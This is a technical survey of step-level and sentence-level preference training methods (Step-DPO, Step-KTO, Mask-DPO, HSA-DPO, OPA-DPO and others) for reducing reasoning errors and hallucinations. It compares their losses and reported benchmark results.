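$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^+\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^+\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^-\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^-\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)\right].$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss with the correct steps moved into the prompt, so it doesn't directly raise or lower their probability, just as with any prefix that two responses share. The loss also leaves out the steps after the error. This avoids the problem that minimal rewriting has with knock-on changes, such as those in steps 5 and 6 of the example, which contain no new mistake.

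However, Step-DPO still assigns credit uniformly within each step. With $\beta=0.4$, the value used for the 7B models, the coefficient at the start of training is 0.2 on every token of both steps. In the example, training penalises the sound plan of adding multiples of 12 as strongly as the incorrect 30. The policy may learn to prefer division, even though it only needed to add correctly.

The check on the final answer catches some of the judge's mistakes. If GPT-4 had named step 5, the new continuations would have started from the false 30 and most would have failed, so the example would probably have dropped out. If it had named step 2, which was correct, the starting model would often have written another correct step 2, and training would have penalised one correct step in favour of another. Naming a step too early is therefore the more harmful mistake in this example. A continuation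 can also reach the right answer through a faulty step, and Lai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 or a person check the chosen steps too.

### Why the judge does not write the correction

Lai and colleagues tried having GPT-4 write the better step itself, using a 7B model whose accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-level problems, was 54.8%. Training with GPT-4's corrections raised accuracy to 55.1%, and training with steps sampled from the 7B model raised it to 55.8%. They attribute the difference to the very low probability that the starting model gives GPT-4's wording, which the policy then has trouble raising.

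One reason may be that the DPO loss depends on how many times likelier a step has become relative to the reference model, not on how likely it was to begin with. Suppose training makes a chosen step 50 times as likely. If the starting model wrote that step in 1% of attempts, the policy now writes it half the time. If the starting model would have written it once in a billion attempts, the policy still almost never writes it, although the loss has fallen by the same amount. The policy may learn something more general from the unfamiliar step, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. OPA-DPO, a later method for image descriptions, had a similar problem with a stronger model's corrections.

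*GPO* (2025) contains a theorem that points in the same direction. It concerns pairs of next steps where both steps are samples from the reference model and the preference between them depends on their advantage $A$, meaning how much a step raises the expected reward compared with the reference model's average next step. The best policy under DPO is then the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log\pi(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,s_{<i};s_i)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

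where the average is over solutions from the reference model. In other words, the policy imitates the reference model's own steps, with more weight on the steps that help. A step written by GPT-4 falls outside this result. Step-DPO comes closer to its conditions, although a verdict of right or wrong is only a rough substitute for the advantage.

Sampling the correction also limits what Step-DPO can teach. If none of the continuations reaches the right answer, there is no chosen step and the problem drops out of the training data. The method can make a policy more reliable at steps it sometimes gets right, but it cannot directly teach steps that the starting model never finds. A judge's correction may be the only source of those steps, even though its wording is unfamiliar to the policy.

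### Comparisons on MATH

Lai and colleagues compared DPO and Step-DPO on two Qwen2 models that they had first fine-tuned on 299,000 worked solutions. Each method used 5,000 preference pairs.

| Accuracy on MATH | Before preference training | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

The test set has 5,000 problems, so Step-DPO's lead over DPO is 40 problems for the 7B model and 80 for the 72B model. At each size, the Step-DPO and DPO versions answer the same problems, so only problems that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. If there are $n$ such problems, chance alone gives the difference in scores a standard error of about $\sqrt{n}$ problems. Suppose $n$ is 500, a tenth of the test. The standard error is then about 22, and a lead would have to exceed about 45 problems to pass the usual 95% threshold.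 The 7B result would narrowly fail, while the 72B result would pass easily and would still pass if $n$ were 1,000.

The case for self-sampled steps is weaker, because their lead over GPT-4's corrections is 35 problems and Lai and colleagues report it for only one model. These calculations also leave out variation between training runs. Changing only the random seed can shift a method's score by several tenths of a point, and each figure appears to come from a single run.

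Even if Step-DPO reliably beat DPO, that wouldn't show how much GPT-4 helped by locating the error, because Step-DPO's pairs also share a correct opening and are much shorter than whole solutions. Some of the benefit could come simply from comparing short continuations of the same text. A useful control would resample from a randomly chosen step of the same wrong solutions, just as Cao and colleagues gave their extra rewards to random tokens.

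The evidence that Step-DPO helps at all is stronger. Training on all 10,000 pairs raised accuracy on MATH by 1.0 to 3.0 points for all eight models that Lai and colleagues tried. One of them, DeepSeekMath-RL, had already been through reinforcement learning and still rose from 51.7% to 53.2%. Doubling the pairs from 5,000 to 10,000 left Qwen2-7B at 55.8% and raised Qwen2-72B by 0.6 points. On Odyssey-MATH, a harder competition set, the two 72B models gained 2.8 and 3.1 points. The 2024 AIME, an American invitational competition, has only 30 problems, which is too few to draw conclusions from. On it, one of the 72B models went from 1 correct answer to 3 and the other from 5 to 4.

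Larger models gained more, and Lai and colleagues suggest that these models have more unused ability for Step-DPO to bring out. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that the benefit comes from the judge's greater ability. In their comparison, GPT-4-1106 scored 64.3% on MATH, and a later version, GPT-4-Turbo-0409, scored 73.4%. The fine-tuned Qwen2-72B scored 61.7%, close to GPT-4-1106, yet it gained 3.0 points, while the much weaker Qwen2-7B gained 1.0. Finding an error may be easier than solving the problem, so a judge of similar ability could still be useful. Larger policies may also write better corrections from the same prefix.

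### Step-KTO: labels for every step

Step-DPO trains on only a small part of each solution. *CPL* (2024) argues that pairs built around the first error explore too little of the solution space, even if their labels are more accurate. Two methods from 2025 keep step-level credit but train on all the steps.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, started from KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad and so needs no pairs. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, sees a reference solution and marks each of the policy's steps as right or wrong. If $r_h$ is the log-ratio of step $h$, its loss is

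$$\ell_h=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r_h-z))\big] & \text{if the step is right,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z-r_h))\big] & \text{if the step is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are fixed weights and $z$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model on steps in general. Training raises the log-ratio of right steps above this baseline and lowers that of wrong steps below it. Step-KTO adds a second term of the same form for the whole response, based on the final answer. For a sound step in a failed solution, the two terms pull in opposite directions. For the wrong step they pull together. The judge's marks therefore soften the penalty on sound steps, where Step-DPO removes it.

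Lin and colleagues also reran Step-DPO, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct instead of GPT-4 to locate the first wrong step. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning, and they dropped problems it failed to solve in eight attempts. The table shows accuracy after one round of training on MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and AMC23 (40 competition problems). IRPO is a variant of DPO for whole responses with an added imitation term.

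| Method | MATH-500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.4% | 35.0% |
| KTO | 56.2% | 32.5% |
| Step-DPO | 56.8% | 27.5% |
| IRPO | 58.2% | 35.0% |
| Step-KTO | 59.4% | 22.5% |

Step-KTO solved 13 more MATH-500 problems than Step-DPO. If the two policies disagreed on 100 of the 500, the standard error would be 10 problems, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On AMC23, Step-DPO solved 11 problems and Step-KTO solved 9, both fewer than the 14 solved before training. IRPO, which doesn't use feedback on individual steps, beat Step-DPO on both tests. The rerun therefore supports Lai and colleagues' finding that Step-DPO improves on the starting model, but provides no evidence that locating the first error works better than a well-chosen method for whole responses.

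Unlike Step-DPO, the other methods were trained for further rounds, each using new solutions from the latest policy. After three rounds, Step-KTO reached 63.2% on MATH-500 and KTO reached 60.6%. Comparing these two methods is a better test of the step labels, because both use the same loss on the whole response. The difference is again 13 problems, though Step-KTO also led on AMC23, by 19 problems to 14.

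With larger policies, the advantage over KTO on MATH-500 after one round shrank to 0.6 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.0 for Llama-3.3-70B. The judge was no more capable than these policies, except that it was given the reference solution. A smaller advantage would be expected if a stronger judge helps more, but these policies also started at about 75% and had less room to improve, and the differences are only three and five problems.

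Lin and colleagues also had another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, check solutions with correct answers for wrong steps. It found wrong steps in 27.3% of them before training, 21.1% after three rounds of KTO, and 19.9% after three rounds of Step-KTO. The last two percentages each represent about 64 solutions, out of slightly different totals. KTO, which doesn't use step labels, achieved most of the reduction that Step-KTO did.

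### Full-Step-DPO: replacing the outside judge

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object both to the neglected steps and to the cost of having GPT-4 or people find errors. They describe Step-DPO as closer to a way of constructing data than to a new loss. Their method changes DPO's gradient so that each step has its own weight, and takes the weights from a process reward model, a model that scores the steps of a solution. If $q_i$ is the score of step $i$, between 0 and 1, the weights in chosen and rejected solutions are

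$$\alpha_i^+=\frac{e^{\gamma q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma q_j}},\qquad \alpha_i^-=\frac{e^{-\gamma q_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma q_j}}.$$

High-scoring steps get more weight in a chosen solution, and low-scoring steps get more weight in a rejected one. A value of $\gamma$ near zero gives every step in a solution the same weight, and a very large value puts all the weight on one step, much as Step-DPO does.

To train the reward model, Xu, Mao and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem from a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B. They labelled every step of a solution 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so correct early steps are labelled 0 if a later mistake makes the answer wrong. The labels are still useful because many solutions have similar openings. If three quarters of the solutions with a given opening succeed, the loss is lowest when the model scores that opening at 0.75, so the score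 estimates the chance of success after each step. Earlier methods estimated that chance by sampling several continuations from every step. Xu, Mao and colleagues found that this extra sampling changed accuracy by only about one point, while their labels took 8.5 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip.

However, a low score does not pinpoint an error, because a solution's chance of success stays low once it has gone wrong. Later steps therefore also score badly and get extra weight in a rejected solution. The fall in score from one step to the next, which Nikulkov uses to find errors, would isolate the mistake better. The weighting was also mild. With $\gamma=0.5$ and scores between 0 and 1, no step can get more than $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ times the weight of another in the same solution. In one arithmetic answer from Xu, Mao and colleagues, the reward model gave 0.93 to a sound first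 step and 0.36 to a wrong second step. In a rejected solution, the wrong step would have counted only 1.33 times as much as the sound one.

They tested the method on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with these results on MATH:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
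| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Xu, Mao and colleagues evaluated Lai and colleagues' released Step-DPO models for DeepSeekMath and Qwen2 and found gains of 1.2 and 1.0 points. Lai and colleagues had reported the same gains, from slightly higher starting points. Xu, Mao and colleagues trained the other two models themselves with the released code and data; one gained 0.7 points and the other lost 0.8. The released data did not come from these two models, so the chosen steps were off-policy. This could explain the weak results, given Lai and colleagues' own result with GPT-4's corrections.

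Full-Step-DPO did better than Step-DPO in all four cases, but by only 0.3 and 0.5 points for the two stronger models. The weighting may not be the only cause, because the reward model also selects which solutions to pair, and making the weights add up to one stops long solutions from counting for more than short ones. But Xu, Mao and colleagues report that accuracy fell when $\gamma$ was too low or too high, which suggests that the weighting matters to some extent. The method also relies on an outside judge more than it appears to. They describe building only one process reward model, from Qwen2-7B, which solves far more of these problems than MetaMath-Mistral or Llama-3-8B. It therefore acted as a stronger judge for those two policies, which had the largest gains.

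Other researchers have kept the basic method but changed the judge. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Step-DPO as a baseline, with step labels from a process reward model instead of GPT-4. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes tree search as a common way to build step-level preference pairs, since it estimates each step's value from the solutions that branch from it. The survey also covers extensions to agents, including CausalFlow, which changes individual steps in a failed run to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a corrected version.

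### Step-Controlled DPO: creating errors at known positions

One can also avoid using a judge by controlling where the policy makes its mistakes. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) cut a correct solution after a random step $k$ and had the same model continue from there until it produced a wrong answer. They made mistakes more likely by raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Starting with a high temperature produced garbled text, so they began at 1.1 and added 0.05 at each step, up to 1.4. The original ending is the chosen continuation and the wrong ending is the rejected one. Training mixes these pairs with ordinary DPO pairs.

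Because the first $k$ steps came from a correct solution, the error must come after them. Its exact position is unknown, so the loss covers all the later steps. If the cut is after step 4 and the model first goes wrong at step 7, training also penalises steps 5 and 6. Step-DPO would penalise only step 7, provided the judge found it. The errors also differ in kind, because Step-DPO learns from mistakes the policy made under normal sampling, whereas a raised temperature may produce ones it would otherwise rarely make.

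Lu and colleagues compared their method with DPO on the ordinary pairs alone, and with DPO on a larger set of ordinary pairs that matched their own method's total. These are the results on MATH:

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by Lu and colleagues | 43.2% | 45.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 28.7% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
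| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 42.9% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8% | 57.6% | 57.5% | 58.1% |

Step-Controlled DPO scored highest for every model, beating the better DPO run by 2.0 points for one model and by 0.3 to 0.5 points for the others. For MathCoder, giving DPO more data of the same kind lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so differences of half a point are hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues give no error bars because repeated training would have taken too many resources.

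DPO raised MetaMath-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 28.2% to 28.7% in Lu and colleagues' experiments but lowered it from 28.2% to 24.8% in Xu, Mao and colleagues'. Lu and colleagues trained the model with $\beta=0.5$ and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, while Xu, Mao and colleagues list a $\beta$ of 0.05 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for preference training. The lower $\beta$ and higher learning rate both let a policy move further from its starting point. DPO's results on Qwen2-7B also differed between studies, with accuracy almost unchanged in Lai and colleagues' study but falling to 20.0% in Xu, Mao and colleagues'. A step-level method's lead over DPO can therefore depend more on how well the experimenters tuned DPO than on how well the errors were located.

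Step-Controlled DPO also assumes that a solution with a right answer contains only right steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 such solutions and found errors in 2 of 369 steps, far fewer than the 27.3% of solutions that QwQ flagged for Lin and colleagues. However, Lu and colleagues drew their solutions from training problems, which included easy ones, and had already removed any that contained an error message or an apology. QwQ may also have flagged some solutions wrongly. The assumption is less safe on harder problems without such filtering, and it matters equally for Step-DPO, which accepts a chosen step because the solution reached the right answer.

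## Sentence-level penalties for false statements

One wrong step in a mathematical solution usually invalidates the steps after it, but the sentences around a false statement in a description or biography can still be true. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the objects named in photograph descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The average description named 5.1 checkable objects, of which only 0.8 were hallucinated, meaning absent from the photograph. A judge can check each sentence against the image or a reference text, and training can penalise only the false ones.

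However, a policy can also avoid these penalties by writing less, which improves its score on some common measures. Suppose each object in a description has a 5% chance of being false. A description of ten objects then has a 40% chance of containing an error, while one of five objects has a 23% chance, although the policy is no better at recognising objects. AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images with annotated objects, therefore reports several figures, including the share of descriptions with any false object, the share of named objects that are false, and coverage, which is the share of annotated objects that the description mentions.

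### Severity scores in HSA-DPO

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces HSA-DPO, a method designed to prioritise the worst errors in training, such as describing an object that doesn't exist, over lesser ones such as a wrong colour. GPT-4 or GPT-4V labels each sentence of a response with the type of error (object, attribute or relationship), a reason, and a severity score. A score of 1 means a minor detail, 2 a noticeable one, and 3 an error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene. GPT-4 labelled image descriptions using human annotations of the objects and their positions, while GPT-4V, which accepts images, labelled answers to reasoning questions.

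Xiao and colleagues used these labels to train a detector from an open model. The detector marks the errors in new responses, and LLaVA-1.5-13B, another open model, uses those marks to rewrite the responses. Each rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. The researchers put the cost of 16,000 pairs at $600, compared with $1,600 for GPT-4V's annotations and $4,800 for human ones.

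If sentence $j$ of the rejected response has severity $h_j$, or 0 if it is accurate, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta S\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad S=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}h_j,$$

where $T$ is the number of sentences and $x$ includes the image. The severity is an average over the whole response, and it scales the whole rejected term.

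Suppose a five-sentence description of a kitchen gets the colour of a kettle wrong (severity 1) and invents a dog (severity 3). Then $S=(1+3)/5=0.8$. The table below gives the coefficients on the rejected response's tokens at the start of training, with $\beta=0.1$. The last column shows what they would be if each sentence were weighted by its own severity.

| Sentence | Severity | DPO | HSA-DPO | Severity as sentence weight |
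|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accurate | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2. Wrong colour | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3. Accurate | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4. Invented dog | 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 5. Accurate | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |

HSA-DPO therefore penalises the sentence with the dog error no more than the one with the kettle error, or than the accurate sentences. Severity only affects how heavily the response as a whole is penalised. If the dog were the only error, $S$ would be 0.6, and if the kettle were the only error, it would be 0.2. The penalty exceeds DPO's only when the average severity is above 1, which requires errors in many of the sentences. The scaling also prevents the updates from the two responses from fully cancelling on a shared opening. If the rewriter leaves sentence 1 unchanged, its tokens have a coefficient of 0.05 in the chosen response and 0.04 in the rejected one, so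 training raises their probability slightly, whereas it would lower their probability if $S$ were above 1.

What makes HSA-DPO local is mainly the rewriting, which changes the sentences that the detector marked. Results on AMBER for LLaVA-1.5 fit this reading:

| Training | Descriptions with a false object | Named objects that are false | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 7.8% | 51.0% |
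| Rewrites made without the detector | 32.4% | 7.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4V's feedback on whole responses | 27.3% | 5.0% | 53.6% |
| Rewrites made with the detector, ordinary DPO | 15.5% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| HSA-DPO | 13.4% | 2.1% | 47.3% |

Without the detector, the rewriter had to find the errors itself, and training on its rewrites helped little. This is strong evidence that marking the errors helped, although the detector also gave reasons, from which the rewriter may have learned what the image showed. Severity weighting added much less. Its gain over ordinary DPO was about 21 of the 1,004 descriptions, which would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the two policies disagreed on fewer than about 115 of them.

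The share of named objects that were false fell by almost three quarters, so the policy did more than shorten its descriptions at random. Coverage also fell, by 3.7 points. The policy may have learned to leave out objects it had low confidence in, which would make its descriptions more reliable even if it got no better at recognising what is in the image.

### Making revisions likelier before DPO

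In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that methods of this type waste much of the judge's work, because the policy would be very unlikely to write the corrected responses. DPO's penalty for drift from the reference model is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. As the reference model's probability for a revision approaches zero, the divergence needed for the policy to write it with any fixed frequency above zero approaches infinity. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy can never learn such a revision.

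That conclusion holds only in the limit. If the reference model would write a revision once in a billion attempts, a policy that writes it half the time must diverge from the reference by about 9.7, which carries a penalty of 0.97 units of reward at $\beta=0.1$. A strong enough preference could outweigh that penalty. As with GPT-4's corrections in Step-DPO, the practical obstacle is that the loss can fall while the policy still almost never writes the revision. Yang and colleagues examined 200 heavily revised responses and found that ordinary DPO had barely changed the policy's log-probabilities for them.

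Their method, OPA-DPO, fine-tunes the policy on GPT-4V's revisions of its responses before running DPO. GPT-4V receives the image, the policy's response and an approximate ideal answer. It scores each sentence from 1 (completely wrong or irrelevant) to 4 (accurate), classifies any error as an image-recognition or language error, and revises the sentence as little as possible. It can also add essential information that the response lacks. The policy then trains on the revisions and the ideal answers by ordinary imitation, which keeps raising their probability however unlikely they were at first. The fine-tuned model becomes both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO.

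The DPO stage combines three terms. The first trains the policy to prefer both the ideal answer and the revision to the original response, and weights sentences by GPT-4V's scores when comparing the revision with the original. The second trains the policy to use the image, by favouring the correct text with the intact image over the same text with 30% of the pixels masked. The third discourages drops in the probability of the correct responses.

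Yang and colleagues say that the weights should focus training on erroneous sentences, but their published values give an accurate sentence a weight of 2.5 and a completely wrong one a weight of 1, which may be a misprint. Removing these weights, along with similar ones in the image term, raised the share of AMBER descriptions with a false object from 11.6% to 12.6% for a 7B policy and from 12.8% to 14.6% for a 13B one. Because it is unclear which weights were used, this result is weak evidence about the value of severity weighting.

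Fine-tuning made a much larger difference. With 4,800 examples, the results on AMBER were:

| Policy and training | Descriptions with a false object | Named objects that are false | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 34.7% | 7.7% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% |
| DPO stage only | 22.6% | 3.8% | 48.0% |
| OPA-DPO | 11.6% | 2.2% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 31.8% | 6.8% | 51.9% |
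| Fine-tuning only | 21.4% | 5.2% | 54.1% |
| DPO stage only | 27.5% | 5.7% | 50.4% |
| OPA-DPO | 12.8% | 2.4% | 48.3% |

For the 7B policy, fine-tuning before DPO halved the share of descriptions with a false object at almost the same coverage, so the improvement didn't come from naming fewer real objects. Fine-tuning on GPT-4V's revisions raised coverage slightly, and DPO then lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

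The baselines included several earlier preference methods for image descriptions. The best of them for the 7B policy, RLAIF-V, used 16,000 examples and left a false object in 16.2% of descriptions, with coverage of 50.4%. HSA-DPO reached 13.4% with the 13B policy, close to OPA-DPO, without a fine-tuning stage. HSA-DPO's rewriter was LLaVA-1.5-13B, the same model as the policy, so its revisions probably already used wording the policy might produce.

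Yang and colleagues acknowledge that OPA-DPO makes policies somewhat conservative. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the precision of the 7B policy's "yes" answers rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it gave fewer "yes" answers. They say the details missing from descriptions are often not central. But in one of their examples, the trained policy describes a photograph of a young man looking at his phone without mentioning the phone.

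They also warn that GPT-4V may hallucinate in its feedback, and they mark hallucinations in its comments on a photograph of someone playing a video game. Xiao and colleagues report that 30.7% of GPT-4V's own AMBER descriptions contained a false object, not far below LLaVA-1.5's 36.4%, although GPT-4V covered much more of each image. Checking a response with an ideal answer for reference should be easier than writing a description. Even so, the policy learns to imitate, and then to prefer, any false detail that GPT-4V adds to a revision.

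### Masking sentences in Mask-DPO

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a judge that rated as true only 49% of the sentences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to a set of general-knowledge questions. At that rate, even the better response in a pair contains many false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes the model more likely to produce them.

Mask-DPO leaves out the false sentences of the chosen response and the true sentences of the rejected one. If $R_i$ is the log-ratio of sentence $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the judge considers it false and 0 otherwise, the loss is

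$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{i:\,a_i^+=0}R_i^+-\beta\sum_{j:\,a_j^-=1}R_j^-\right)\right].$$

This is the general weighted loss with every weight set to 0 or 1. If the chosen response has six true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected response has three true and five false, training raises the probability of the six true sentences in the chosen response and lowers that of the five false sentences in the rejected one. The other five sentences have weight 0 but still serve as context.

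The judge is ANAH-v2, a model trained to annotate hallucinations, which compares each sentence with reference information. It has an advantage over the policy because of this specialised training and the reference, not because it is more capable in general. Mask-DPO treats a sentence as true if ANAH-v2 labels it as containing no facts or no hallucination, and as false if the label is a contradiction or an unverifiable claim. Vague sentences therefore count as true, and a correct statement that the reference doesn't support can count as false.

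For each of 8,046 training questions, Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers from the policy and paired the answers that had the highest and lowest shares of true sentences. They evaluated the results with ANAH-v2 and with FactScore, which splits a response into individual facts and checks each one. The baselines included FactTune, an earlier method that applies DPO to whole responses. Each cell below gives the number of correct and incorrect items, followed by the factuality score. The items are sentences over the whole test in the first row and facts per response in the other two.

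| Test and evaluator | Before | FactTune | DPO on the same pairs | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions, ANAH-v2 | 461 / 476 (49.2%) | 657 / 499 (56.8%) | 447 / 206 (68.4%) | 548 / 161 (77.5%) |
| Test questions, FactScore | 6.0 / 21.3 (19.4%) | 7.5 / 23.1 (22.7%) | 5.7 / 19.0 (23.4%) | 5.9 / 18.6 (25.6%) |
| Biographies, FactScore | 16.8 / 31.6 (30.3%) | 15.9 / 24.0 (38.0%) | not reported | 12.2 / 15.2 (39.4%) |

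The comparison with DPO on the same pairs isolates the effect of the mask, which added 9.1 points as measured by ANAH-v2 but only 2.1 as measured by FactScore. ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data, so part of the larger gain may come from the policy learning that judge's labelling tendencies, a risk that Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

The results also look less favourable as counts than as percentages. ANAH-v2 counted more correct sentences after training than before, but FactScore counted no more correct facts. Some of the additional sentences may have stated no facts. In an answer about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, the trained policy wrote that its exact purpose "is not well-documented" and ended by hoping the explanation had helped. On biographies, which were not in the training data, the policy gave half as many incorrect facts and 28% fewer correct ones. FactTune's score was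 only 1.4 points lower, and its biographies had about four more correct facts each.

None of the test topics appeared in training, so the policy can't have learned the missing facts from the pairs. One explanation is that it learned to leave out what it was unsure of. Gu and colleagues propose instead that training separates related topics that the model had confused with each other. They found that the policy scored 73.4% when trained on the half of the topics closest to the test topics, and 68.9% when trained on the more distant half. That supports some transfer between related topics, but it also fits the first explanation, since a policy could learn caution on one subject and apply it most readily to similar ones.

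Like Yang and colleagues, they found that training text should come from the policy itself. Using another model's answers reduced the ANAH-v2 score from 77.5% to 59.4%. When the policy could read a reference document while writing the chosen answers, but not the rejected ones, the score fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's.

An independent comparison gives further reason for caution about gains in factuality. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five methods and evaluated the results in the same way. The methods included FactAlign, which adds a sentence-level term to KTO, but not Mask-DPO. After training with FactAlign, web searches supported 34.3% of the claims in the model's biographies, compared with 35.1% before. Apart from one small gain and one misleading one, no method significantly improved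 on the original model. They trained with each method only once, and sometimes for much less time than its developers had, so larger gains remain possible.

The share of supported claims was misleading for a method called FAITH. Its biographies had the highest share, at 37.4%, but averaged only 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model.

### Why penalties shorten answers

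Suppose training gives a reward of $a$ for each true statement and a penalty of $b$ for each false one. Adding a statement that has probability $p$ of being true raises the expected total if $pa>(1-p)b$, or

$$p>\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If the reward for a true statement equals the penalty for a false one, the policy should include any statement that is more likely true than false. If the penalty is three times the reward, it should include only statements with more than a 75% chance of being true. If true statements get no reward, it should leave out every uncertain statement.

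In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward close to the last case. They trained policies with GRPO, giving an answer a reward of 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise. For Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and coverage of the points on each question's checklist fell from 46% to 33%. For an 8B model, coverage fell from 36% to 16%.

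To fix this, they also rewarded coverage, using checklists drafted by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The checklists made up 40% of the new reward, full support 50%, and winning a comparison with the untrained model's answer 10%. Training with this reward raised the 8B model's fully supported answers to 38% and its coverage to 46%. Rewarding the checklist alone gave 53% coverage but reduced fully supported answers to 15%, below the untrained model's 21%.

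A reward for true statements can also encourage padding. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) therefore gives each claim a reward of $1-\epsilon$ if it is true and $-\epsilon$ if it is false, so including a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being true exceeds $\epsilon$. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user set the required confidence level for each question and trains the model to give as much detail as that level allows.

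DPO methods set this balance less directly, through the choice of pairs. Mask-DPO ranks answers by the share of true sentences, so an answer with four true sentences out of four ranks above one with twelve out of fifteen. Masking then rewards true sentences in the chosen answer, but the ranking does not favour the longer answer for its additional facts. This may be why Mask-DPO's biographies became shorter.

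### Rewarding true content as well as penalising false content

Long and colleagues built a reward for true content into SCAPO, a reinforcement learning method for image descriptions. SCAPO assigns credit to subsentences, short segments of a response. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) also concerns the loss of object coverage after preference training.

To check the policy's descriptions, Long and colleagues listed 160 objects that the policy often mentioned. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, recorded whether each object was present in each of 5,000 photographs. Training looks up these labels and doesn't call the judge again. People checked random samples of 30 photographs per object, and Long and colleagues refined the judge's instructions until a new sample contained no errors. An error-free sample of 30 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

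With the settings they used, the reward for a subsentence is

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it names any absent object,}\\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no object on the list,}\\ +1 & \text{if it names a present object for the first time,}\\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats objects already named.}\end{cases}$$

The first condition that applies decides the reward, and every token in the subsentence receives that reward as its advantage. If the policy writes "A man sits on a bench, a dog lies beside him, a bicycle leans on the wall, and the mood is calm", and there is no dog, the four subsentences get $+1$, $-1$, $+1$ and $-0.1$. GRPO would give all four the same advantage, so the false statement about the dog could reduce the probability of the correct statements about the bench and the bicycle.

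Long and colleagues compared this with rewards for whole responses, using the same labels. When the reward only penalised hallucination, the share of named objects that were false fell to 4%, but coverage collapsed. When the reward combined accuracy with coverage, coverage rose, but the false share also rose, to 17%. Rewarding coverage was therefore not enough by itself, and the more precise credit appears to have limited the false share. Crediting individual objects rather than subsentences was unstable and increased both coverage and the false share.

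The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

| Test | Named objects that are false, before → after | Coverage, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from MS COCO, new labels | 11.8% → 9.4% | 50.5% → 69.6% |
| Photographs from MS COCO, original labels | 15.1% → 13.4% | 64.3% → 73.7% |
| AMBER | 4.9% → 4.8% | 64.0% → 73.2% |

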